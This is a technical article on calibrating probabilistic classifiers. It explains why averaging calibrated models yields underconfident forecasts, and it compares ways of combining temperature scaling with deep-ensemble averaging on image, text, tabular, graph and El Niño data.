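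A function fitted on a small calibration set only estimates the best one, and can be worse than no correction. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show this on German credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, then combined them by averaging their probabilities and, separately, by "stacking", which feeds both probabilities into another logistic regression. They recalibrated each of the four models with a non-decreasing function, of the same type as isotonic regression, fitted on separate data. The table gives the log loss on test data before and after recalibration.

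| Model | One split of the data | Average of 100 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 → 0.55 | 0.565 → 0.640 |
| Random forest | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.501 → 0.549 |
| Average of the two | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.496 → 0.601 |
| Stacking | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.504 → 0.589 |

On the single split, recalibration made three of the four models worse. Over 100 random splits, it made all four worse on average, including the logistic regression, which had improved greatly on the single split. The average Brier scores rose by only 0.001 to 0.006. A large rise in log loss with a small rise in the Brier score is typical of a few confidently wrong predictions, which is how isotonic regression usually fails.

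With only a few hundred calibration cases, temperature scaling and Platt scaling are safer than isotonic regression. Cross-validation can make better use of scarce data by training the model several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and fitting the recalibration function to the predictions for the parts left out. With or without cross-validation, the recalibrated probabilities are worth using only if they have a lower log loss than the original ones on cases used for neither training nor fitting.

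## Why an average of calibrated probabilities is not calibrated

The average of several calibrated models' probabilities is usually not calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate why with two scores for a yes-or-no event. Each score is always 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common.

| Score 1 | Score 2 | Average | True rate of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
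| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

When score 1 is 0.25, the event happens in none of the cases in the top row and half of those in the row below, or 25% overall. When score 1 is 0.75, the rates are 50% and 100%, or 75% overall. Score 1 is therefore calibrated, and so is score 2 by symmetry. But their average is not calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75.

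Suppose two independent risk factors are each present in half of all patients. The disease develops in none of the patients with neither factor, half of those with one, and all of those with both. Two calibrated models each use a different factor, and each gives a probability of 0.25 when its factor is absent. When both models give 0.25, the patient has neither factor, so the true risk is 0. The average is still 0.25 because averaging doesn't combine the separate evidence from the two absent factors. Unequal weights don't help, since any weighted average of 0.25 and 0.25 is 0.25.

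The same thing happens with less tidy data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado simulated cases with two correlated features and fitted a separate logistic regression to each feature. The two models were nearly calibrated, but their average was much less well calibrated.

### The theorem and its predecessors

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts of an event is always uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, provided that the forecasts differ in some share of cases and more than one has a positive weight. Lacking sharpness means that the average's values are too close together. For example, the average might be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 when the true rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

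Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) credit two earlier results in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that a linear pool, the statisticians' name for a weighted average of probabilities, is "incoherent". Suppose each of several experts reports the correct probability given what that expert knows. If the reports differ and all the weights are positive, their weighted average cannot always equal the correct probability given all the reports. The 2010 theorem is stronger because it shows that the average is not even calibrated, and a forecast can be calibrated without using all the information in the reports.

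Hora (2004) considered forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, where each forecast is a whole probability curve, and used Fourier analysis to prove that a mixture of two distinct calibrated curves is uncalibrated. The journal version of Gneiting and Ranjan's paper, *Combining predictive distributions* (2013), contains a shorter proof that covers any number of forecasts, and yes-or-no events too. The proof uses the percentile of each day's forecast curve at which the actual temperature fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The mixture's percentile is the weighted average of the members' percentiles. Averaging different quantities with the same variance gives a smaller variance, so the actual temperature lands near the middle of the mixture too often, which means the mixture is too wide.

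Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, trace part of the excess width to disagreement between the forecasts. Suppose two temperature forecasts have independent errors, each with a variance of 4, and each forecast distribution correctly has that variance. The midpoint of the two forecasts has an error variance of only 2. But the mixture has an average variance of 6, which is each forecast's variance of 4 plus 2 because their centres differ. Knüppel and Krüger suggest leaving out the part due to disagreement, which would reduce the variance to 4 here.

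### A proof for yes-or-no events

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive an identity that proves the theorem for yes-or-no events in a few lines. For a forecast p and an outcome Y of 1 or 0, define

D(p) = E(Y − p)² − E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the Brier score. The second is the Brier score the forecast would have if it were calibrated, because an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Every calibrated forecast therefore has D = 0. Some uncalibrated forecasts also have D = 0, but this does not affect the proof.

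Multiply out the squares and use Y² = Y. The result is

D(p) = E[Y − p − 2pY + 2p²]

Now replace p with a weighted average of several forecasts p₁, p₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1. The terms Y, −p and −2pY simply average. The term 2p² does not, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the values differ. Working out the difference gives

D(Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢD(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E(pᵢ − pⱼ)²

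If every member is calibrated, the first sum is zero. The double sum measures how much the members disagree and is positive unless they are identical. If the members differ, D is therefore negative for the average. A calibrated forecast cannot have a negative D, so the average is not calibrated.

In the four-group example, the two scores differ by 0.5 in half of the cases, so their mean squared difference is 0.125. The double sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, with a weight of ¼ each time, which gives 0.0625. Calculating D directly gives the same magnitude. The average has a Brier score of 0.15625, whereas a calibrated forecast with the same values would have 0.21875, a difference of −0.0625.

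Rahaman and Thiery call a forecast well calibrated if it equals the true probability for every input. Under that definition, any two well-calibrated forecasts of the same event would be identical, so the theorem would not apply to any pair of forecasts. The proof needs only ordinary calibration, which many different forecasts of the same event can satisfy.

The sign of D also shows the direction of the error. Another way to write D is

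D(p) = E[(Y − p)(1 − 2p)]

The factor 1 − 2p is positive for forecasts below 0.5 and negative for those above. A negative D therefore means that the average is underconfident. On balance, the event happens less often than forecast when the forecast is below 0.5 and more often when it is above 0.5.

This holds overall, but the average can still be overconfident at a particular value. Suppose that two models both give 0.25 in 40% of cases, both give 0.75 in another 40%, and disagree in the remaining 20%, with each model giving the higher value in half of the disagreements. Suppose also that the event happens in 7.5%, 70% and 95% of these three groups, respectively. Each model is calibrated. For example, when model 1 gives 0.75, the rate is 70% in four fifths of the cases and 95% in the rest, or 75% overall. Yet the average is 0.75 only when both models give 0.75, and the event then happens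 70% of the time. The errors are larger at the other two values, with a rate of 7.5% when the average is 0.25 and 95% when it is 0.5.

### The size of the error

The theorem guarantees an error but not a large one. Write p̄ for the average forecast and V for the mean squared distance of the members from it, Σᵢ wᵢ E(pᵢ − p̄)², which is half of the double sum above. Now fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from p̄. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so the line has a slope of 1. For the average, the covariance is the weighted mean of the members' variances, which equals Var(p̄) + V. The slope is therefore

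1 + V / Var(p̄)

In the four-group example, V and Var(p̄) are both 0.03125, so the slope is 2. Stretching the average by a factor of 2 around the base rate of 0.5 turns 0.25 into 0 and 0.75 into 1, which are the true rates. Whenever calibrated members differ, the slope is above 1 and the true frequencies are more spread out than the averages, which explains why the averages lack sharpness.

The slope also sets a minimum for the error. The root mean square gap between the average and the true frequency is at least V divided by the standard deviation of p̄. If this standard deviation is 0.3 and the members typically lie 5 percentage points from their average, V is 0.0025 and the minimum error is 0.8 points, which would be hard to detect even with 10,000 test cases. If they lie 15 points from it, the minimum is 7.5 points. The minimum grows with the square of the members' disagreement, so averaging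 nearly identical calibrated models need not do much harm.

For individual cases, the error can be large even if the models give the same probability. Gneiting and Ranjan revisit an example in which two forecasters each see one of two independent pieces of evidence, a and b, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The event has probability Φ(a + b), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both forecasters correctly report 80% based on their own evidence, the probability given both pieces is 99%, but any weighted average of their reports is 80%. If one reports 80% and the other 20%, the correct probability is 50%, which is the simple average.

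### More than two classes

With many classes, the effects of averaging depend on the form of calibration. The table covers averages of members that are not all identical.

| Property that every member has | Does the average have it? |
|---|---|
| Overall class frequencies are right | Always |
| Classwise calibration | Never |
| Full calibration | Never |
| Top-label calibration, two classes | Never |
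| Top-label calibration, three or more classes | Sometimes, but only without a gain in accuracy |

Wu and Gales prove that averaging the members' predictions preserves a weak property, the match between a class's average predicted probability and its overall frequency. If 12% of photographs show a cat and every member gives "cat" an average probability of 12%, the ensemble's average probability for "cat" is also 12%.

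The theorem for yes-or-no events applies to each class separately. For example, if the members' probabilities for "the photograph shows a cat" are calibrated but differ, their average is uncalibrated. Classwise calibrated members that are not identical differ on at least one class, so their average is not classwise calibrated. It is not fully calibrated either, because full calibration implies classwise calibration.

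A simulation by Wu and Gales shows how large the classwise error can get. They drew random true probabilities over four classes for a million cases. For each of ten ensemble members, they paired the cases at random and gave both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities. Every member was calibrated, but the average of the ten was off by about 7 percentage points. If a case has a true probability of 0.9 for some class, it contributes 0.45 to its predicted probability and its partner contributes 0.125 on average, for a total of 0.575. When a single member predicts 0.575, the prediction can come from many different pairs, and the class occurs 57.5% of the time. Averaging ten members evens out the differences between partners, so an average of 0.575 almost always belongs to a case with a much higher true probability, typically around 0.85.

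For top-label calibration, Wu and Gales compare confidence with accuracy over the whole dataset. Suppose one ensemble member assigns three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another assigns them (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The members' confidences are 0.7 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.65, but the averaged probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with a confidence of 0.5. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of its members, because it is the mean of the probabilities they assign to a single class, and no member assigns that class a higher probability than its own top class.

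Now suppose that confidence matches accuracy overall, both for every member and for the average. Then

accuracy of the average = its confidence ≤ mean confidence of the members = mean accuracy of the members

An average of calibrated members can be calibrated only if it is no more accurate than its members are on average. People usually combine models to gain accuracy, and this gain makes the average underconfident. If calibrated members are right 80% of the time and their average is right 83% of the time, the average has a mean confidence of at most 80%, so it is underconfident by at least 3 percentage points. The average can also be underconfident without any gain in accuracy. In the four-group example, each score has an accuracy and a mean confidence of 75%. Their average is also right 75% of the time, but its mean confidence is 62.5%.

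The average can be top-label calibrated if the members differ only on the less likely classes. Suppose that two members always give class 1 a probability of 0.6, and that it occurs 60% of the time. Each gives class 2 either 0.1 or 0.3, and class 3 the rest. As before, the four combinations are equally common. Class 2 never occurs when both members give it 0.1, occurs in 20% of cases when they differ, and occurs in 40% when both give it 0.3. Each member is fully calibrated. Their average always predicts class 1 with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it is top-label calibrated. But it is not fully calibrated, because class 2 never occurs when the average gives it 0.1.

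With two classes, members cannot differ only in the probabilities they give to classes below the top one. D has the same value if p is the confidence and Y indicates whether the prediction is correct, because replacing an event with its opposite reverses the signs of both Y − p and 1 − 2p. Top-label calibration therefore also requires D = 0, but D is not zero for the average of distinct calibrated members.

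With three or more classes, top-label calibration of the members is also not enough to determine whether the average is calibrated. Suppose the average predicts "cat" for a photograph, but one member gives its highest probability, 0.5, to "dog". That member could give "cat" 0.2 or 0.4 without changing its own top-label calibration, but the average's confidence in "cat" would be different. If the average's accuracy is the same in both cases, its confidence can match that accuracy in at most one of them.

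Rahaman and Thiery also look at entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of averaged probabilities is never lower than the mean entropy of the members. For the pair above, it is 0.94 and the mean is 0.85. Averaging therefore spreads the probabilities out, whatever the number of classes. This does not show that the result is wrong, because entropy does not depend on the outcomes.

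### When an average is calibrated

An average is calibrated if, among cases with the same average, the event happens at a rate equal to that average. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider the situation where the true rate given all the scores depends only on their average s, and call this rate φ(s). The average is then calibrated exactly when φ(s) = s for every value of s that occurs. In the four-group example, φ(s) = 2s − 0.5, which equals s only at s = 0.5.

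According to Wu and Gales, the average is calibrated if all members are calibrated and, for every class and every probability p, they assign p to the same set of inputs. This condition holds only when the members give the same probabilities for every input, in which case averaging changes nothing.

If the members differ, their average can be calibrated only if at least one of them is not. By the identity, the average has a D of zero only if the members' mean D equals the double sum. That sum is positive, so the members must be overconfident on balance. Suppose the two models in the four-group example give 0 and 1 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. Each is overconfident by 25 points, since it is always certain but right only 75% of the time. But their averages are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which are the true rates.

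Recalibrating these two models separately would change their probabilities back to 0.25 and 0.75 and spoil a perfectly calibrated average. More generally, averaging can either repair or damage calibration, depending on how overconfident the members are and how much they disagree. (Experiments on ensembles of neural networks find both.)

### Why averaging still improves scores

The theorem may seem to conflict with decades of experience. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes a 1989 review by Clemen, which called the evidence that combining predictions raises accuracy "virtually unanimous". Part of this success is a mathematical certainty. For the Brier score, the following holds in every single case:

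(p̄ − Y)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − Y)² − Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The Brier score of the average is therefore the members' mean Brier score minus V, so it is never higher than that mean and is lower whenever the members' predictions differ. With more than two classes, the same equation holds for each class, and the terms are summed over classes.

The log loss has a similar guarantee because the curve −log p bends upwards, so that its value at an average is never above the average of its values:

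−log(Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ(−log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the true class. If two members give that class 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. Both guarantees hold even if the members are neither calibrated nor accurate.

The averaged forecast's score is being compared with the mean of the members' scores, so the best member may still beat the average. In the earlier example of two groups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the group-specific forecast had a Brier score of 0.09 and the constant forecast had 0.25. Averaging the two forecasts gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a score of 0.13, which is better than the mean score of 0.17 but worse than the group-specific forecast's score.

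Averaging models' probabilities does not guarantee better accuracy, because the average can be wrong even when most of the models are right. Suppose three models choose between two classes. Two of them give the true class a probability of 0.51, and the third gives it 0.10. The first two are right, but the average probability of the true class is only 0.37, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

A proper score, such as the Brier score, can improve while calibration gets worse because calibration error is only one part of it. The table splits the Brier scores in the four-group example into calibration error, grouping loss (the loss from giving the same predicted probability to cases with different true probabilities) and the uncertainty that remains when both predictions are known.

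| Forecast | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either score alone | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Average | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15625 |
| Average after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Either score alone groups patients who have neither risk factor with patients who have one. The average separates them, which removes the grouping loss of 0.0625, but it assigns the wrong probabilities to the resulting groups, which adds a calibration error of 0.03125. The net improvement is therefore 0.03125.

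The same V appears in both the theorem and the guarantee. Averaging calibrated members lowers the actual Brier score by V. It also moves the probabilities towards the middle, which raises the expected value of p(1 − p) by V. This expected value is the Brier score the forecast would have if it were calibrated. In the example, both scores start at 0.1875, then the actual score falls to 0.15625 and the expected score rises to 0.21875. The gap of 2V between them is the double sum in Rahaman and Thiery's identity. The more the members disagree, the more averaging improves the actual score, and the more the averaged probabilities understate the forecast's accuracy.

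## What averaging does to ensembles of networks, and when to recalibrate

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, called members, that usually share one design and learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. Each member trains separately. For a new input, the ensemble outputs the plain average of the members' probabilities:

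p̄ = (1/M) · Σₘ softmax(zₘ)

Here M is the number of members and zₘ is the list of logits from member m. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) attribute most of the differences between members to the random starting weights, and a smaller part to the order in which each member sees the training examples. Older ensemble methods also give each member a different random sample of the data, but this often harms deep networks because each one learns from fewer distinct examples. Training and running M networks takes about M times as much computation as one, but accuracy usually rises because the members make different mistakes.

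Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers their confidence, which improves calibration if the networks are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated. Early studies reported that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks, and many people came to see this as a general property of ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery attribute the finding to the overconfidence of the networks in those studies.

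Simple bookkeeping covers both cases. Over a whole test set,

ensemble's overconfidence = members' overconfidence − gain in accuracy − drop in confidence

where a negative result means underconfidence. If the members are overconfident by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 4 points and confidence falls by 6, the two match overall. If the members start at zero, the same changes leave the ensemble underconfident by 10 points.

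### Calibrated members, underconfident ensemble

Rahaman and Thiery tested this on CIFAR-100 with ResNets trained on the full training set. They compared three procedures: averaging the networks' original probabilities, temperature scaling each network separately before averaging, and averaging the original probabilities before fitting a single temperature to the result. ECE is in percentage points.

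| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of unscaled members | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single members, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of unscaled members, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

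The first two rows show the same result as the early studies, and the next two show the opposite. Temperature scaling improved the members' ECE, log loss and Brier score but worsened all three for their averaged probabilities. The ensemble of nearly calibrated networks had a higher ECE than the original overconfident networks.

Of the 13.2 points, 7.6 came from the rise in accuracy, from 70.8% to 78.4%. If the scaled members' average confidence was about equal to their accuracy, the other 5.6 came from a drop in confidence, to about 65%.

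The average of unscaled members was probably underconfident too, although its ECE had improved. The members' mean confidence was at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, and an ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the mean confidence of its members. The ensemble could be overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall, which is too little to explain an ECE of 5.9. Rahaman and Thiery also found that the best temperature for an average was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averaged probabilities needed sharpening. Averaging had probably turned a large overconfidence into a smaller underconfidence, a change of direction that the two ECEs alone do not show.

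Averaging itself produced most of the improvement in log loss, from 1.17 to 0.782, and the final temperature lowered it only to 0.770.

### More members, larger error

Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, are often underconfident before any averaging. Rahaman and Thiery trained such networks on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Mixup cut the ECE of a single network from 20.7 to about 7 points. Averaging the networks then undid much of that gain, and the ECE grew with the number of members.

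| Number of members | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the average | 7.3 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| ECE after fitting one temperature | – | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| Brier score after fitting one temperature | – | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.406 |

Rahaman and Thiery's identity for yes-or-no events explains the shape of this growth. It says that averaging shifts the forecast towards underconfidence by the mean squared difference between members, counted over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Of the M² pairs, M are of that kind and contribute nothing. If any two different members differ by the same amount d² on average, the total shift is

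(1 − 1/M) · d²

Two members therefore produce half of the largest possible shift, four produce 75%, eight 88% and fifteen 93%. ECE is a different measure, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but the measured values follow the same pattern closely. Adding 7 · (1 − 1/M) to 7.3 points gives 12.6, 13.4 and 13.8 for the ensembles of four, eight and fifteen members.

A temperature fitted to an ensemble of four is therefore not right for an ensemble of 15, and anyone who adds or removes members should fit it again. Little changes beyond about 15 members, the size at which Rahaman and Thiery found that most measures of performance levelled off.

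### Four orders of averaging and scaling

Temperature scaling can enter an ensemble at different points. Rahaman and Thiery compare four procedures:

| Procedure | Ensemble probabilities | Temperatures to fit | Can scaling change the ensemble's predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ) | none | – |
| Scale each member, then average | (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ / Tₘ) | M | yes |
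| One shared temperature inside the average | (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ / T) | 1 | yes |
| Average, then scale | softmax(log p̄ / T) | 1 | no |

The second and third formulas look alike, but their temperatures minimise different losses. In the second, each Tₘ minimises the log loss of one member on its own. In the third, T minimises the log loss of the average, and the individual members need not be calibrated.

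The fourth procedure treats the ensemble as a single network. It raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum. With T = 0.5, averaged probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) become (0.25, 0.16, 0.01) after squaring and (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) after division. As with a single network, the predicted class stays the same.

Applying a temperature to each member before averaging never changes that member's predicted class, but it changes how much each member influences the average. Suppose three members choose between two classes, and their logits for class 1 minus their logits for class 2 are 1, 1 and −3. Their probabilities for class 1 are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, which average 0.503, so the ensemble predicts class 1. With a shared temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.62, 0.62 and 0.18. The average falls to 0.476, and the ensemble predicts class 2. Such reversals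 happen only when the ensemble is nearly tied, and in published experiments they have changed accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point in most cases.

Rahaman and Thiery ran all four procedures on five small image datasets, with 30 mixup-trained networks per ensemble and 50 different draws of the validation images. Averaging without recalibrating was uncompetitive on most datasets and measures. Scaling each member before averaging did better, but not as well as the last two procedures, which performed about equally. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping the most extreme members, did not consistently help.

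In these experiments, the shared temperature worked by leaving the individual networks slightly overconfident, which roughly offset the drop in confidence caused by averaging. Averaging first and scaling afterwards gives a similar result more simply. It needs only the averaged probabilities, so it also works when the individual networks' logits are no longer available.

### Cases where the order made little difference

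Wu and Gales ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with four network designs and ensembles of ten. They trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures and tested on 10,000. They also tried a more flexible correction, which sorts the averaged predictions into six confidence ranges and gives each range its own temperature. The table shows the ensembles' ECE in percentage points.

| Members | Accuracy | No correction | Scaled before averaging | Scaled after averaging | Six temperatures after averaging |
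|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The difference between scaling before and after averaging was larger than the reported uncertainty only for LeNet. For DenseNet-121, the uncorrected ensemble was already about as well calibrated as the corrected ones, apparently because averaging happened to cancel its members' overconfidence.

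These figures seem to conflict with the 13.2 points that Rahaman and Thiery measured after scaling each member first, probably because the temperatures were chosen for different purposes. Wu and Gales chose theirs to minimise ECE, but do not specify whether this meant each member's ECE or the ensemble's. Their reliability diagrams show underconfident ensembles when every member has the temperature that suits it best, so the small errors in the table are easier to explain if the separate temperatures were fitted to the ensemble. In that case, scaling "before averaging" is close to the shared-temperature procedure.

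When temperatures were fitted to minimise ECE, all three corrections lowered the ECE for DenseNet-100 but raised the log loss, from 0.670 to between 0.678 and 0.691. Fitting them to minimise log loss instead cannot raise it on the calibration set, because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Wu and Gales also calibrated the ensemble of each of the four designs, then averaged the four ensembles with weights chosen to maximise the likelihood of the held-out labels. The weights ranged from 0.02 for LeNet to 0.49 for the Wide ResNet. The weighted average had an ECE of 2.2 points, slightly higher than that of any of the four calibrated ensembles. It therefore needed its own calibration, and one further temperature lowered its ECE to 1.2 points.

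### Tuning the members as a group

Fredsgaard and Schmidt extended the comparison beyond photographs. They used ensembles of four networks for CIFAR-10 images and for NCI1, a set of chemical compounds represented as graphs. They used ensembles of eight for Covertype, a large table of forest data, and for AG News, a collection of news articles. They chose the temperatures by log loss and repeated each experiment five or ten times. The table gives ECE in percentage points when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures. "Own" means that they fitted a separate temperature to each member, and "shared" means that they fitted one temperature to the average.

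| Dataset | Members, unscaled | Members, own | Members, shared | Ensemble, unscaled | Ensemble, own | Ensemble, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| AG News | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Covertype | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NCI1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The trade-off between calibrating the members and calibrating the ensemble is clearest on CIFAR-10, where separate temperatures gave the best-calibrated members but the worst-calibrated ensemble. The shared temperature did the reverse. On AG News, separate temperatures more than halved the members' calibration error but doubled the ensemble's. The shared temperature changed almost nothing there, so the unscaled ensemble's confidence was already about right. Covertype was well calibrated throughout, which left little to correct.

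On NCI1, both kinds of scaling increased the ensemble's ECE. But a 5% share of this dataset provides only about 164 compounds for fitting, and the test set has 822, few enough for chance alone to produce an ECE of roughly 3 points. The log loss barely changed, from 0.440 without scaling to 0.443 with either kind. This is weak evidence against the shared temperature, but it suggests that recalibrating a reasonably calibrated ensemble on little data can do harm.

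Fredsgaard and Schmidt also repeated the comparison between applying a shared temperature before averaging and applying one afterward. The two methods gave nearly identical log loss and ECE on all four datasets, with a single run on each.

The same reasoning applies to choices made during training. People usually tune weight decay, the penalty on large weights, for one network and then use that setting for every member. On three of the four datasets, the ensemble did best with a somewhat weaker penalty than a single network did. Tuning for the ensemble lowered the ECE from 0.9 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. On Covertype, it raised the ECE from 0.1 to 0.4 points but reduced the error rate from 3.3% to 3.2%. Tuning this way requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate setting, which is often not worth the extra computation.

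Changing the early-stopping rule gave a clearer advantage. Stopping each member when its own validation loss stops improving keeps the members well calibrated, but averaging them then tends to make the ensemble underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead stopped all members together when the ensemble's loss stopped improving. The members trained for longer and generally ended with worse individual log loss and calibration, but the ensembles had lower error rates and log loss. Temperature scaling did not consistently improve these ensembles further, probably because the members were already overconfident enough to offset the loss of confidence from averaging.

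### Which held-out data to use

Fitting a temperature to the average requires labelled cases that none of the members trained on. A common way to save data is to have each member hold out a different part of the training set, but then each case is used to train most of the members, which leaves no new data for testing the full ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on the training set instead, with and without extra mixup, and found no version that worked.

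As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt arrange the members in a ring and let neighbours share half of their held-out data. Half of member 2's held-out cases are also unseen by member 1 and the other half by member 3, so every pair of neighbours can be tested together. This wastes less training data than one common set. When 20% of Covertype was held out, the ensemble's error rate was 3.4% with overlapping sets and 3.6% with a common set.

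However, pairs only approximate the full ensemble. By the formula above, averaging two members produces only half of the maximum shift towards underconfidence, while averaging eight produces 88%. A temperature fitted to pairs should therefore be too high for all eight. The AG News results are consistent with this. With 5% held out, the shared temperature gave an ECE of 2.8 points when fitted to pairs and 2.1 when fitted to all eight members.

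In most of their experiments, a common set of 1% to 5% of the data worked best. Larger sets left too little data for training. On CIFAR-10, raising the share from 5% to 20% increased the ensemble's error rate from 4.3% to 4.7%.

Recalibration can fail badly when the calibration set is very small. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, the shared temperature raised the average log loss from 0.129 to 0.544. The ensemble was wrong on about 4% of images, so roughly one in eight sets of 50 would contain no mistakes. On such a set, the fitted temperature shrinks towards zero, as it does on training data, and the probabilities become far too extreme. Rahaman and Thiery also used 50 images on CIFAR-10 without this problem, but their ensemble was wrong on about 30% of them. The number of mistakes in the calibration set is therefore a better guide than its size to whether the set is large enough. In Fredsgaard and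 Schmidt's experiments, 250 images, with about ten mistakes, were enough for a stable result on CIFAR-10.

### El Niño forecasts

Most networks in the experiments so far needed a correction step to become well calibrated. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) found the same problem with members that were well calibrated without one. The networks forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Each network received three months of sea-surface temperatures, ocean heat content and winds, and predicted which of four equally common states, from La Niña to El Niño, would hold in each of the next 24 months.

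The data came from climate model simulations, which provide far more years than the historical record. McAfee and Barnes used 20 simulations for training, 5 for validation and 25 for testing. They built three ensembles of 100 networks each, trained on different spans of simulated years, and compared them on the years 1850 to 1949.

Averaged over the 24 months, each ensemble had higher accuracy and better proper scores than all 100 of its members, but a worse ECE than almost all of them. The ensembles were still fairly well calibrated, though underconfident, mainly in forecasts for the next few months. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the best single network had a better log loss and Brier score than the ensemble, although the ensemble was more accurate.

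Part of this came from training each network on all 24 forecasts at once. The noisy long-range forecasts seem to have made the short-range ones slightly underconfident even before averaging. McAfee and Barnes therefore trained separate ensembles of ten networks, each for a single forecast horizon. The best members no longer scored better than their ensembles, but the ensembles were still underconfident.

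Because the error depended on lead time, McAfee and Barnes fitted a separate temperature to the averaged probabilities for each month of lead time. This brought the ensembles' ECE into the range of their members' and removed the short-range deficit in log loss and Brier score. A single temperature for all 24 months would have been a compromise, because short-range forecasts needed more sharpening than long-range ones.

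### Calibrating agreement and disagreement separately

A temperature applied after averaging uses only the averaged probabilities, which don't show whether the ensemble's members agreed. If an ensemble gives two classes 50% each, every member may have assigned them 50%, which suggests that the input is ambiguous. Alternatively, half of the members may have assigned nearly 100% to one class and half to the other, which suggests that the networks have not learned to handle such an input. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but usually not aleatoric uncertainty.

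Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, calibrate the two separately. Their method has two fitted constants. The first, c₁, is a temperature for all members. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's logits zₘ and the members' average logits z̄:

(1/M) · Σₘ softmax( [z̄ + c₂ · (zₘ − z̄)] / c₁ )

The method applies a shared temperature inside the average when c₂ = 1, and gives all members the same logits when c₂ = 0. The method tries a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

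For example, suppose an ensemble of two members chooses between two classes. On the first input, both members' logits favour class 1 by 2. On the second, one member's logits favour class 1 by 5 and the other's favour class 2 by 1, so the average lead is again 2. The averaged probability of class 1 is 88% on the first input and 63% on the second. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2, the first probability rises to 92% and the second falls to 50%. A single temperature applied to the averages would move both up or both down.

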